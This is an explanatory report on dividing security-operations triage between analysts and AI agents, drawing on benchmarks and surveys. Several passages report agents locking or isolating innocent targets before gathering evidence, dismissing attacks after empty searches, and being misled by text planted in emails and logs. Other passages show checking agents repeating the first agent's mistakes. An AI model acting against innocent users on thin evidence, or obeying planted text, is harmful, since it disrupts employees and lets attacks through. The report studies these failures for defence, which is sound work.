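# Human review of AI in security operations: dividing the work, designing the review screen, and assigning responsibility

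## What a security operations centre decides, and where AI has entered

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computer systems for attacks, investigates the warnings its tools produce, and responds when an attack is real. Some organisations staff their own; others buy the service, often for nights and weekends only. *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), a yearly survey by the security-training organisation SANS, found that the most common team size was two to ten people and that 79% of centres ran around the clock. In the past few years, centres have begun to give part of the investigating to AI systems. The analysts who staff the centres check the results and are responsible for them.

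### One alert, from detection to containment

An invented case illustrates the work. A clerk in a finance department normally signs in from one city during office hours. At 02:40 on a Tuesday, someone signs in to her mailbox with the right password from a country where she has never worked. Eleven minutes later, a new rule on the account forwards every message containing "invoice" to an address outside the company. Criminals who take over business mailboxes often set up such rules, according to Microsoft's *Alert classification for suspicious inbox forwarding rules*. But a clerk on holiday who is worried about a late payment might set up the same rule.

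The mail service writes both events to its logs. The SOC's log platform, or SIEM (security information and event management), collects those logs along with records from the rest of the network and compares them with detection rules. A match produces an alert, a notice that some activity may be an attack. Alerts also come from endpoint agents, programs on each computer that record what runs there. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports that endpoint alerts trigger a response at 86% of respondents' centres, log-platform alerts at 78%, and reports from users at 77%.

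The next step is triage, the first examination of an alert, which ends in closing the alert or escalating it (passing it to a person for further investigation). *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual division of labour, in which tier 1 analysts triage alerts, tier 2 analysts investigate incidents, and tier 3 analysts do forensic work and hunt for attacks that no alert has revealed.

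The forwarding rule alone would not worry a tier 1 analyst much. The security vendor Palo Alto Networks rates this kind of alert "Low" on its reference page, *Exchange inbox forwarding rule configured*, which lists the checks to make: read the rule's conditions, look for abnormal logins, look up the outside domain's reputation, and investigate the network address behind the rule. The second check turns up the 02:40 sign-in, which makes the alert more serious. A procedure from the software vendor Thread treats an inbox rule plus a sign-in anomaly as a takeover until someone proves otherwise. The analyst is to ring the employee on a number already on file, not one from the ticket, and let her describe any rule she made before telling her what the rule does. Presumably this is because an attacker could have planted the number in the ticket, and a sleepy employee may agree to whatever she hears.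 The procedure treats an employee who doesn't answer the same way as one who doesn't recognise the rule.

The analyst must now reach a verdict of benign, malicious or uncertain. If the verdict is malicious, the next step is containment, an action that limits the attack. Here the SOC disables the account and deletes the rule. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, goes further in *Identify and Remove Suspicious Email Forwarding Rules*, which tells responders to examine the account owner's devices for malware that can rewrite mailbox settings and to search the account's audit logs, because attackers often leave themselves several ways back in.

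Software already took some of these steps before language models arrived. Many centres run scripted playbooks, which are fixed sequences of checks and actions, on a SOAR ("security orchestration, automation and response") platform. The script in Palo Alto Networks' *Exchange forwarding rule configured* looks up the forwarding address and suggests a block if the address is malicious. It then looks for suspicious signs, such as an unusual location or a user with a high risk score, and if it finds at least two, it automatically carries out mild "soft response" actions.

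Within an hour, the centre has decided whether the alert merits attention, whether it indicates an attack, who else should look at it, and whether to lock a finance employee out of her account. Each decision can err towards too much caution or too little.

### Two errors and the base rate

A SOC misses an attack (a false negative) if it closes the alert on a hijacked mailbox, and acts on a false alarm (a false positive) if it locks out a clerk who set up her own email forwarding. The detector can make either error first, by failing to flag an attack or by flagging harmless activity, and whoever triages its alerts can make either error again.

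How many alerts are false depends heavily on how rare attacks are among the events a detector examines, and less on the detector's quality than most people expect. The rarity of attacks affects the base rate at triage, which is the share of alerts that are real attacks. Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, of which 10 are attacks, and it detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. It would raise about 110 alerts, of which about 100 would be false.

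| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Harmless events | 99.9 | 9,890.1 | 9,990 |

The analyst receives about 110 alerts, roughly 10 true and 100 false. The chance that any one alert is real is 9.9 / (9.9 + 99.9), or 9%. A perfect detection rate would raise that only to 9.1%, while cutting the false-alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise it to about 50%. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never raised an alert would be right about 99.9% of the events and catch nothing.

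Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument with less favourable numbers. He imagined a small installation that writes a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching ten records, so that 2 records in 100,000 belong to an attack. Even a detector that caught every one of those records would need a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Axelsson doubted that people would tolerate a much lower share, because studies of operators in power stations and mills suggested to him that most would lose trust in a device once half its alarms were false. He noted that nobody had run the experiment in computer security.

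The best measurement of how many alerts reflect real attacks comes from one academic centre. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) analysed 115 million network alerts that the SOC of the US National Center for Supercomputing Applications collected between 2018 and 2022, at a rate of 24,000 to 134,000 a day. About 0.01% of the alerts were connected to a successful attack. At least 27% recorded failed attempts, and 49% were benign triggers, meaning that the detector matched what it was built to match but the activity had a legitimate business reason. The clerk's holiday forwarding would be one of these. Better detection rules would not remove it, because the mail logs don't show that she is on leave and made the forwarding rule herself.

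Yang and colleagues acknowledge that one centre cannot represent all others. The centre they studied has nine staff and an unusually open research network, and its equipment blocks some suspicious addresses without human involvement. They also had no access to endpoint alerts, so their counts are a lower bound for that centre. Their more important finding for human review is that four of the eleven successful attacks in the period were undetectable from the network alerts, so even careful review of those alerts could not have caught them.

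Figures for ordinary companies are much less reliable. The abstract of *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (Fuchs, 2026) gives a figure of "upwards of 3,000" alerts a day without a source. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) puts the median organisation at roughly 100, based on a survey of 250 people for Prophet Security, which sells AI for this work. Some of this thirtyfold gap may come from whether people count raw notices or bundles that software has already grouped. Dropzone AI, another vendor, says that 55% of alerts are never investigated, a survey result that appears in ITPro's *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*. The vendors' figures deserve less weight than counts from logs because they are survey results from companies that sell products to address the problem.

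The claim that many teams have more alerts than they can examine is more credible than any particular figure. Fuchs cites the 2025 SANS survey as finding that two-thirds of teams cannot keep pace. According to Ndichu and colleagues, analysts under that load suppress whole classes of alert, skim by severity, and rely on the tool's own severity score. A team that skims by severity would pass over the clerk's forwarding rule, which was rated "Low". Teams can also narrow a detection rule so that it fires less often, but *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that this permanently changes the rule, whereas triage only disposes of single alerts.

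### Three kinds of AI

Vendors use "AI" for at least three things in this setting, and they leave the analyst with quite different work.

A scoring model takes the features of an alert and returns a number or a rank. It might move the clerk's alert from the bottom of the queue to the top because the sign-in was unusual for her. The analyst still does the whole investigation of each alert, but takes the alerts in a different order.

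A chat assistant is a large language model that answers analysts' questions, such as what the forwarding rule does or how to search for other sign-ins from the same address. Brett Candon of Dropzone AI, which sells the alternative, complained to ITPro that such tools are "restricted by human capacity". The criticism is fair, because an assistant can only help with alerts that an analyst opens.

That alternative is the triage agent, an AI system, usually built on a large language model, that queries the security tools itself and drafts a verdict. Given the clerk's alert, it could retrieve her past sign-ins, look up the outside domain, read the rule, and write a paragraph concluding that an attacker has probably taken over the account. Candon describes his company's agent as read-only, meaning that it collects evidence but cannot change anything. The analyst now receives a finished investigation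 and has to decide how much of it to repeat, since the agent may have done it badly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is about such failures.

There is little research on how these systems perform in working centres. Ndichu and colleagues reviewed 87 core studies of AI for alert screening and found that only a small subset used evidence from production or the field.

### In the loop, on the loop

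A system has a human in the loop if it must wait for a person's approval before acting, and a human on the loop if it acts while a person supervises and can intervene. The forwarding-rule playbook allows both. The block on a malicious address is a suggestion, so an analyst decides whether to apply it. The soft responses go ahead without approval, and an analyst can at most reverse them.

Either arrangement protects the organisation only if the person examines what the system has done. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough independent checking, and the low base rate of attacks arguably encourages it. When nearly every alert is harmless, an analyst who approves every "benign" verdict unread will be right nearly every time, and nothing in an ordinary week will correct the habit. Axelsson worried that operators would stop believing alarms. With a triage agent,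 the same low base rate gives them reason to stop questioning "benign" verdicts, and a missed attack produces no warning when it happens.

### How far AI has spread, and how well it works

*2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026), which had 536 respondents, provides the fullest current figures. Active use of AI in security strategy rose from 50% in 2025 to 78% in 2026. Most of that use is at an early stage, with 33% of users calling their deployment early production and 21% still experimenting, while 27% call it mature production. Only 7% describe AI that operates with very little oversight.

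Reported problems have also increased. Some 63% of respondents saw significant shortcomings when AI detected or responded to threats, up from 45% a year earlier. About two-thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past twelve months, and 9% said this had happened more than twenty times. The rise in reported shortcomings doesn't show that the tools got worse, because more teams now depend on them for more of the work, which exposes more failures.

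The answers about measuring success are more troubling. The most common measure is time and cost savings, at 45%. Only 25% track recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, and 17% track the AI's false-positive rate. A team that doesn't track recall can know that its AI saves three hours a day without knowing how many attacks it closes as benign.

Bromiley also asked where respondents would trust AI decisions without human involvement. Almost half (49%) chose threat classification and 37% chose alert triage, but only 30% chose confirming that a threat is real. In the earlier example, that confirmation locks the clerk out of her mailbox. In Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks*, Bromiley recommends verifying in proportion to the consequences of being wrong.

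These numbers warrant some caution. Every respondent's organisation already uses AI or plans to, so the survey provides little evidence about organisations with no plans to use it, and only about a tenth of respondents are SOC analysts. Bromiley, the author, works for Prophet Security, and SANS (2026) lists fourteen sponsors, including Google and Microsoft, in its announcement of the survey. Such respondents and an author with these ties are likely to favour the technology, so the failure figures are somewhat easier to believe than the adoption figures.

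Crowley surveyed 444 people closer to the work and found almost the same level of use, 79%. But only 36% said AI was part of a defined SOC workflow, while 43% used it outside one. An analyst in that larger group may paste the clerk's sign-in records into a chat window, read the answer and close the alert, with no rule for who should check the answer or what part of it to keep.

Centres that want a person to be accountable for such decisions have three questions to settle. The first is which parts of a case software can decide, and which need someone who knows the business or can ring the clerk. The second is how to present the AI's work for review, including what evidence to show and in what order. The third is whether an analyst who receives a wrong verdict will notice the error.

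## How an AI triage agent reaches a verdict, and where it errs

Which parts of a case an AI triage agent can decide depends on how it reaches a verdict. The agent starts with the text of a single alert and gets information about the rest of the organisation only from the searches it runs. When its verdict is wrong, those searches are a good place to start looking for the cause.

### The loop

The agent is a large language model connected to ordinary software that can query the log platform. The model writes a search request in a fixed format, and the software runs the search and adds the result to the model's input. This repeats until the model writes a verdict or reaches its search limit.

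The agent starts with a low-severity alert that a new rule in the finance clerk's mailbox began forwarding messages containing "invoice" to an outside address at 02:51. A sensible first query is for the past day's sign-ins to the account, which include the foreign sign-in at 02:40. The agent then retrieves ninety days of sign-ins and finds that all the others came from her home city. It also searches for earlier mail to the outside domain and finds none.

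The model next has to identify what is still unknown. A fourth query can show whether the same foreign network address signed in to other accounts, but no query can show whether the clerk made the rule herself. The agent should therefore stop there and report that the activity is probably malicious, because the account's first foreign sign-in in ninety days came eleven minutes before the rule was created. It should also note that someone should call the clerk to ask whether she made the rule.

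If the first query had instead used the clerk's full name, in a log that lists people by account name, it would have run without an error and returned nothing. If the model had then treated the empty result as "no unusual sign-ins", it would have had only a low-severity alert and no sign of an intruder, and it might well have closed the case.

### What happened on 1,247 alerts

Blank results matter a great deal. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues) introduces ALERT-BENCH, a test that replays four days of recorded activity from a company network through a working log platform. The agent starts with only one alert. It can search for related alerts, follow a user or address through the records, count events and look for unusual patterns before it must escalate or dismiss the alert. The sample holds 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belong to an attack.

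The researchers tested five common ways of organising an agent's reasoning, all on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Some of the counts below are calculated from other totals in the paper.

| Approach | How it investigates | Attack alerts missed, of 225 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Up to three searches, then a verdict in one pass | 91 (40%) |
| ReAct | Up to five searches, each chosen after reading the last result | 116 (52%) |
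| Self-Consistency | Three separate ReAct investigations, then a majority vote | 122 (54%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict | 115 (51%) |
| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then sets itself checking questions and revises | 158 (70%) |

The simplest approach missed the fewest attacks and cost the least. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert and did worst.

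Empty search results partly explain the missed attacks. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. Across the five approaches, 211 of the 602 missed attacks came from investigations that found no records. The habit of dismissing alerts after empty searches is hard to spot from outside because such investigations also produced 937 correct dismissals. It would look even more reliable in a centre where attacks are rarer than in this sample.

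Asking the model to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 wrong. Self-Refine raised more false alarms (65, up from 8), while Chain-of-Verification caught fewer attacks (67, down from 121). In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 reversals, the review had retrieved no new records, so the model was mostly rereading the same evidence.

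In four of the five approaches, the agent also retrieved fewer records before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, even though a dismissed alert may never be looked at again.

### What the proposed improvement changed

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA to address these failures. A Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict. An Executor, which contains no language model, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. An Adversary checks the proposed verdict and the evidence for contradictions and gaps, without seeing the Strategist's reasoning. A Judge then decides the case or sends it back for more evidence. The Judge needs concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert, and can dismiss one only with positive evidence of a harmless explanation or after a search complete enough to justify closing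 it.

On the same 1,247 alerts and with the same model, AIDA missed 7 attacks, while the best of the five approaches missed 91. AIDA sent 18.4% of alerts to analysts, nearly all of them real attacks, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the others. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

The paper's results suggest that the cross-examination reduces false alarms rather than helping the system catch more attacks. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of them with 5 false alarms. The full system also caught 50, with 1 false alarm, but processed more than five times as much text. In the main test, the Judge overturned the Strategist 31 times, each time correctly dismissing a false alarm, but never caught an attack that the Strategist had proposed to dismiss.

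The drop in missed attacks therefore seems to come mostly from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions are to treat dismissal as the higher-stakes decision, to try other search terms when a search returns nothing, and to bear in mind that the alert's own text may be the only trace an attack leaves. The researchers didn't test these instructions separately from the rest of the design, and they adjusted them using 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may make the result look better than it would on new data. Still, a centre buying a triage agent could reasonably ask what the agent does after an empty search before asking how many agents debate the verdict.

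The low miss rate mostly reflects AIDA's performance on two noisy steps in a single campaign, which produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts. In those steps, the attacker guessed at directory names on a web server and scanned a WordPress site for weaknesses. Only two alerts record the attacker gaining administrator rights, and AIDA missed one of them. Two alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but they are the kind a centre would least want to miss.

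AIDA escalated 12 of the 1,022 benign alerts in the test, or 1.2%. At the base rate that Yang and colleagues measured outside the test, a similar error rate would produce roughly a hundred false escalations for each alert from a successful attack.

GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may search better. The choice of model matters even when AIDA's design is held fixed. Qwen3.5 9B, a small open model, matched GPT-4.1 on the smaller test, while Llama 3.1 8B caught only 5 of the 54 attacks.

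### Investigating a break-in, and acting too soon

Agents have similar trouble once an intruder is inside. *SecRespond* (2026) gave 23 models the disk contents of ten compromised cloud machines, along with the alerts and scan results from a security product, and asked for a full account of the intrusion and a plan to repair the damage. The models reliably found what the alerts pointed to but struggled to search the disk for intrusions that had raised no alert. No model fully detected and repaired the damage on any machine.

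Unlike the previous two tests, *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) lets the agent act. In its simulation, an attacker gets in through a phishing email, uses stolen credentials, moves to other machines and tries to take data out. The agent has 15 steps in which to read logs and emails, and it can isolate a computer, block a domain or reset a user's account. Barnes scored each agent on the actions it took and ignored the claims in its report.

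All four models tested identified the real threat when they acted, but they also acted against innocent targets. GPT-5.2 took containment action in all 40 of its incidents, on average at about the fourth step, and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 waited until about the eleventh step, acted in 62.5% of incidents and took a wrong action in 45%. Across the models, only 38% to 54% of containment actions came after the agent had fetched trustworthy evidence about the target. In the mailbox case, an agent like this might correctly lock the clerk's account but also lock a colleague's because his name appeared in one of her messages.

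The exact percentages deserve less weight than the pattern. Forty incidents per model is a small sample, Barnes works for a company in the field, and he gives no figures for human responders on the same incidents. Each incident contains a real attack, whereas most alerts in a working centre do not come from an attack. Each also contains text planted to mislead the agent, which attackers can put in any email or log field that an agent reads. But the results do measure identifying the culprit separately from taking no action against anyone else, two abilities that a single accuracy score would combine.

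### Why a second automated check may repeat the first one's error

Having a second agent check an unreliable one helps less when both make the same mistakes. If each misses 10% of attacks and their errors are unrelated, together they miss 1%, but they still miss 10% if the second accepts everything the first got wrong.

The ALERT-BENCH results allow a rough test of which case is closer to the truth. The five approaches' individual miss rates imply that, if their errors were independent, all five would have missed about 9 of the 225 attack alerts. Tsegai and colleagues found that all five missed 26. Some alerts may be hard for any investigator, but the effect on a centre is the same. The overlap is far from complete, since at least one approach caught each of the other 199 attacks. Escalating whatever any of the five flagged would have raised the detection rate to 88%, but would also have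 produced false alarms on 143 of the 1,022 benign alerts.

Those five worked separately. A checker that reads another tool's conclusions must also deal with that tool's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) measured this problem in a neighbouring field, where language models audit computer code for security flaws with the help of static analysis, meaning software that examines code without running it. Such a tool can raise an alarm ("nothing checks this value") or give an assurance ("line 12 checks this value"). Liu and Gao examined what a model does when the tool is wrong, and whether false alarms and false assurances affect it differently.

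The experiment used 916 pairs of real functions, each with a vulnerable version and its repaired version, and ran 16,572 audits on eleven model configurations from four vendors. The model was given the same code each time with different notes from the tool. Some notes were true, while others falsely stated that a vulnerable function contained the missing check or that a repaired function lacked it. The code provided was enough to refute every false note.

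DeepSeek's deepseek-chat model found 75% of the vulnerable functions when given true notes about their operations, and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. False alarms raised the share of repaired functions that it correctly cleared from 67% to 79%, because they directed the model to the right line, where it found the check that the tool had reported missing.

Liu and Gao then wrote down a prediction and tested it on seven new models. They measured how far false assurances moved verdicts towards "safe", minus how far false alarms moved them towards "vulnerable", each compared with true notes. Zero would mean that both had equal effects. The average was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24). False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of the seven models, by 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the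 eleven configurations. One exception was Kimi-k2.6, which called nearly everything vulnerable and barely moved in either direction.

The models could detect most of the false assurances. When Liu and Gao explicitly asked deepseek-chat to check each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. During ordinary audits, it had disputed 28% of the assurances and 80% of the alarms. The model searches for something when told it is missing, but has a reason to move on when told it is present.

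Telling the model to be careful did not reliably help. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised accuracy on misled cases by 18 points in the first set of functions, but by only about 8 in a fresh set, which was too little to distinguish from chance. Printing the line of code that contradicted the false note made no difference. Adding a separate step in which the model checked every claim against the code worked better. The audit then showed the refuted claims labelled as refuted. On 300 unseen pairs, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances from 54% to 66%, with no loss when the notes were true. A second model, qwen-plus, gained half as much, which could have been chance.

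A triage agent's "benign" verdict has the same form as the false assurances that misled the models in Liu and Gao's study. A second agent that receives the clerk's alert with the note "no unusual sign-ins found" has a reason not to search the sign-ins again. However, Liu and Gao studied code audits rather than alert triage, and they wrote the false assurances themselves.

Withholding the first agent's reasoning, as AIDA does, helps only if the evidence is complete, so a second check is most useful when it runs its own searches. In another recorded attack, AIDA's Strategist searched for a web address that occurred only once in a long scan and found nothing but the alert it had started from. The Adversary and the Judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the dismissal, so AIDA missed the attack.

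### Four kinds of error, by how a reviewer could notice them

An analyst who reviews an agent's verdict can't redo every investigation, so it helps to know where each kind of error would show.

**Invented evidence** is the easiest error to catch. The verdict cites a sign-in or log entry that doesn't exist or doesn't contain what the agent claims. If the verdict identifies the record, the analyst can open it and compare. Software can also do part of this check. AIDA's Adversary, for example, first checks whether each factual claim appears in the collected evidence.

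**Evidence never sought** can't be found by checking the verdict's statements, which may all be accurate even if the agent never looked up the clerk's sign-ins. The analyst has to compare the agent's searches, including those that returned nothing, with what a proper investigation would cover. For a forwarding rule, Palo Alto Networks' list of checks would be enough for this comparison. Without the search history, the analyst has almost no way to detect this kind of error.

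The write-up can create the same gap even after a sound investigation. A practitioner quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) describes spending a significant amount of time on report templates and alert summaries, so analysts have good reason to hand that task over. But choosing what to include takes security reasoning, and *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025) explores ways to improve that reasoning in language models. A summary of the clerk's case could describe the forwarding rule accurately and leave out the foreign sign-in. A reviewer who checked each sentence against the logs would find no errors, and would have to compare the summary with the whole case to notice the omission.

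When an agent has the **right evidence but weighs it wrongly**, a reviewer can spot the error on the page, but only by assessing the evidence independently. One ALERT-BENCH case involved seven successful mailbox logins in three minutes, all by one user from one internal address. AIDA's Strategist classified the logins as an attack with 0.95 confidence. The Adversary's objection was that a mail program reconnecting would look the same and that there were no failed or external logins, and the Judge dismissed the alert. An analyst with some experience of mail servers could have made the same objection from the same records, but might have missed it after looking first at the confidence score.

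**Missing local knowledge** is the hardest to detect from the agent's work, because the agent may have searched and reasoned well. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* describes how analysts read an alert against what they know of the organisation's equipment and past events. Tsegai and colleagues acknowledge that some events stay ambiguous without such knowledge, and they suggest connecting agents to records of account roles, approved maintenance and planned changes. That would settle some cases. For example, an agent with access to the personnel system could find the clerk's leave if it was recorded there. But if she told only her manager, the reviewer would have to know about it already or phone someone to ask.

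## Dividing risk evaluation between analyst and AI

A verdict on an alert combines several judgements, and the AI, the analyst or someone elsewhere in the business, such as an employee's manager, may have the information needed for each. A security operations centre has to separate these judgements before it can decide which to hand over to the AI.

### The judgements inside one verdict

Someone must check whether the activity is real. A sign-in can appear to come from abroad because the clerk's phone connected through a foreign network service, and a misconfigured log can record the wrong time. Checking requires the raw log entries and some knowledge of how those logs go wrong. The AI can fetch the entries faster than a person, but it may need an analyst's help with a log that has known quirks.

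Whether activity is hostile depends on who did it and who authorized it, and logs show this only indirectly. A SOC manager interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* described a language model that kept flagging the company's nightly backups because large encrypted transfers at night look like data theft. The model detected the transfers correctly but lacked the information that they were routine. Giving it the backup schedule could fix that.

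The next judgement is how far the intrusion has spread. In the mailbox case, this means searching for other accounts that the same foreign address signed in to, and for invoices already sent outside the company. The AI is well suited to this repetitive searching, but it can search only what the organisation records. An analyst should know which systems keep no useful logs, so that they don't take "no other accounts affected" to cover systems that nobody searched.

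Two mailboxes can produce identical alerts but differ greatly in value. One may belong to a clerk who files receipts, and the other to a clerk who can change the bank details the company uses to pay suppliers. An asset register may record part of this difference, but the business owner is most likely to know it. The business owner is whoever is responsible for the work a system supports, in this case the head of finance.

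The business owner also knows much of what a response would disrupt. An analyst can explain that disabling the clerk's account stops her email and signs her out of other systems, but the head of finance knows whether forty suppliers are waiting for a payment that only the clerk can release that morning.

The last judgement is how much risk the organisation will accept. Better data can't settle this, so someone with authority has to decide. Senior managers might decide that locking out ten clerks by mistake is better than leaving one hijacked mailbox open until morning. An AI can apply that decision if someone has recorded it. Otherwise, whoever closes the alert is deciding for the whole organisation, probably without noticing.

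| Judgement | Information needed | Who holds it | In the mailbox case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the activity real? | Raw log entries and the logs' known faults | Mostly the AI; the analyst for faults | The logs record a foreign sign-in at 02:40 and a new rule at 02:51 |
| Is it hostile? | Who did it, why, and with whose permission | The AI for past behaviour; the analyst, by asking, for the rest | It is the first foreign sign-in in ninety days, but only the clerk can confirm whether she made the rule |
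| How far has it spread? | Searches across accounts and devices, and a list of what the logs leave out | The AI for searches; the analyst for gaps | Other sign-ins from the address, messages already forwarded, possible malware on her laptop |
| What is the asset worth? | The data and powers that come with the account | The business owner | Whether she can change suppliers' bank details |
| What would a response disrupt? | The technical effect and the work that depends on the account | The analyst for the effect; the business owner for the work | Whether a payment run needs her that morning |
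| How much risk is acceptable? | A decision by someone with authority | Senior management | Whether to lock a finance account on probable evidence before reaching its user |

The judgements also depend on one another. If the agent decides that the forwarding rule is harmless, nobody will ask the head of finance what the mailbox is worth. An early mistake about whether activity is hostile can therefore keep the case from reaching the people who have the missing information.

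### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers studying how to divide the work have mostly asked how much autonomy to give the AI on a task. *A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) adapts the levels that engineers use for self-driving cars into a scale from 0 to 4. Each level has a range of values for autonomy, written A.

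| Level | A | What the AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: Manual | About 0 | Nothing | Read logs, compare events and respond by hand |
| 1: AI-assisted | 0.2–0.4 | Scores alerts and recommends steps | Make every decision |
| 2: Semi-autonomous | 0.4–0.6 | Prepares a response and waits before critical actions | Approve or reject |
| 3: Conditionally autonomous | 0.7–0.8 | Removes phishing emails, blocks addresses and isolates computers | Supervise, and step in when the AI flags doubt or a new kind of attack |
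| 4: Fully autonomous | 0.9–1.0 | Hunts for attacks, contains them and restores systems | Audit periodically and set policy |

Mohsin and colleagues tie these levels to three human roles. People are in control at Level 1, on the loop at Levels 2 and 3, and out of the loop at Level 4, where they mainly audit. The term "on the loop" fits Level 2 loosely, because most people would say a system that waits for approval has a person in the loop.

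A formula gives the appropriate autonomy for a task:

A = 1 − (λ₁C + λ₂R)(1 − T)

C is the task's complexity, R is its risk and T is the analyst's trust in the AI, each between 0 and 1. The weights λ₁ and λ₂, also between 0 and 1, set how heavily complexity and risk count. Human involvement is whatever remains, H = 1 − A. Trust has a formula of its own:

T = α₁E + α₂P + α₃(1 − U)

Here E is how well the AI explains itself, P is its past performance, U is uncertainty, and the three weights add up to 1.

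As a hypothetical example, suppose locking the clerk's account has a complexity of 0.6 and a risk of 0.8, both weights are 0.5, and trust is 0.7. Autonomy is then 1 − 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.79, which falls within Level 3, so the AI would lock the account while an analyst supervised. The scale doesn't cover every possible result. An autonomy of 0.65 falls between Levels 2 and 3, and if both weights are 1, a task with a complexity of 1, a risk of 1, and a trust of 0 has an autonomy of −1.

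The framework also sets trust thresholds for particular tasks, but in words rather than numbers. Blocking a known malicious address requires "high" trust, sorting phishing emails with human review requires "medium", and investigating a previously unknown flaw requires "low" because people do most of that work.

Mohsin and colleagues illustrated the framework with CyberAlly, an assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT models, in exercises where one team attacked a simulated port and another defended it. CyberAlly began at Level 1, with analysts checking everything. As they gained confidence, it moved to Level 2 for phishing and other alerts, and to a conditional Level 3 for low-risk tasks. The paper reports that false positives fell from 70% to 35% and investigation time fell from three hours to one. It reports no trust scores for analysts, no values for the weights, and no measured trust threshold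 for moving to the next level. The framework's thresholds were assumptions that the exercises didn't test. Mohsin and colleagues call misclassifications rare but give no count, and mention that analysts had to reverse some unintended blocks.

For *Navigating Autonomy*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2024) interviewed 27 security experts from 23 organisations between November 2023 and January 2024 to learn how people in the field reason about delegating work to AI. Most of the experts were managers, and the group averaged 15 years' experience. They first considered whether a task suited an AI's abilities, how urgent it was, and how far they trusted the tool. They then weighed the benefits of using AI against the risks, which depended on how often it erred, how much damage an error could do, and whether anyone could reverse that damage.

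Roch and colleagues sorted the answers into five levels, based on an existing scale of automation.

| Level | When experts favoured it | Example tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Decision support | The task needs context, creativity or personal responsibility | Summarising information for risk management, drafting policies |
| 2: Human approval | The task suits AI and can wait, but its effects could be far-reaching | Patching or isolating systems in a major incident |
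| 3: Human veto | The effects are far-reaching or hard to reverse | Experts had difficulty applying this level |
| 4: Execute and inform | Time is short, or someone can limit or undo the effects | Automated penetration testing (simulated attacks on one's own systems), configuring firewalls |
| 5: Fully automated | The task is routine or has little impact | Assigning and checking user privileges, continuous monitoring |

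Assigning user privileges looks out of place at Level 5, since a privilege granted by mistake can give an intruder control of a system. The experts were also mostly imagining future tools, and many had little reason to think about an agent that drafts whole verdicts. Their criteria have held up better than their examples, especially reversibility, which distinguishes a locked account that an administrator can unlock from a forwarded invoice that nobody can recall.

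Yaich, Balondrade and colleagues (2025) broke the work down much further in *Symbiotic Human–AI Collaboration for Augmented Cybersecurity Operations*. They list 29 SOC functions, 13 for observing systems, 11 for responding, and five for learning from incidents. They rated each function by whether it needs fast thinking, slow thinking or neither, by how much attention it takes, and by whether it involves one analyst, several SOC staff, or the SOC and the rest of the business.

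Few functions needed only quick thinking, little attention and one person, the conditions that most favour automation. Their map supports separating a response from the judgement behind it. Technical actions, such as disabling an account, are among the undemanding tasks that one analyst can do alone, while estimating the impact of those actions involves people from outside the SOC.

Yaich and colleagues define four roles for AI agents. An Assistant (Levels 1–2) gives recommendations and never acts independently. An Auto-Pilot (Levels 2–3) carries out scripted actions under stable conditions. A Companion (Levels 3–4) works with a person on ambiguous cases. An Operator (Level 4 and above) decides and acts within set limits, for example when containment is urgent.

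Yaich and colleagues recognise that using such agents creates work, and propose a thirtieth function, "Agent Collaboration and Oversight", to cover it. A tier 1 analyst would approve or challenge what an agent proposes, a tier 2 analyst would adjust the response, and senior staff would configure the agents and set their limits. By the paper's own criteria, much of this work probably needs slow thinking and close attention, which SOCs already lack. Any estimate of the time an agent saves should therefore subtract the time people spend overseeing it. Yaich and colleagues left testing the framework in working SOCs to future research.

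### One level, several judgements

A single level can't describe the mailbox case well. Suppose a centre puts its triage agent at Level 2 on Mohsin and colleagues' scale, so that an analyst must approve before it disables an account. The agent finds the foreign sign-in, concludes that an attacker is responsible, rates the mailbox low in value and proposes the lock, which the analyst approves. Formally, a person made the decision, but the agent judged whether the activity was hostile, how far it had spread and what the mailbox was worth. The analyst may have considered only whether a lock seemed reasonable.

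If the Level 2 agent concludes that the clerk made the rule herself, there is no lock to approve. The agent can then close the case alone, unless the centre also requires approval to close an alert.

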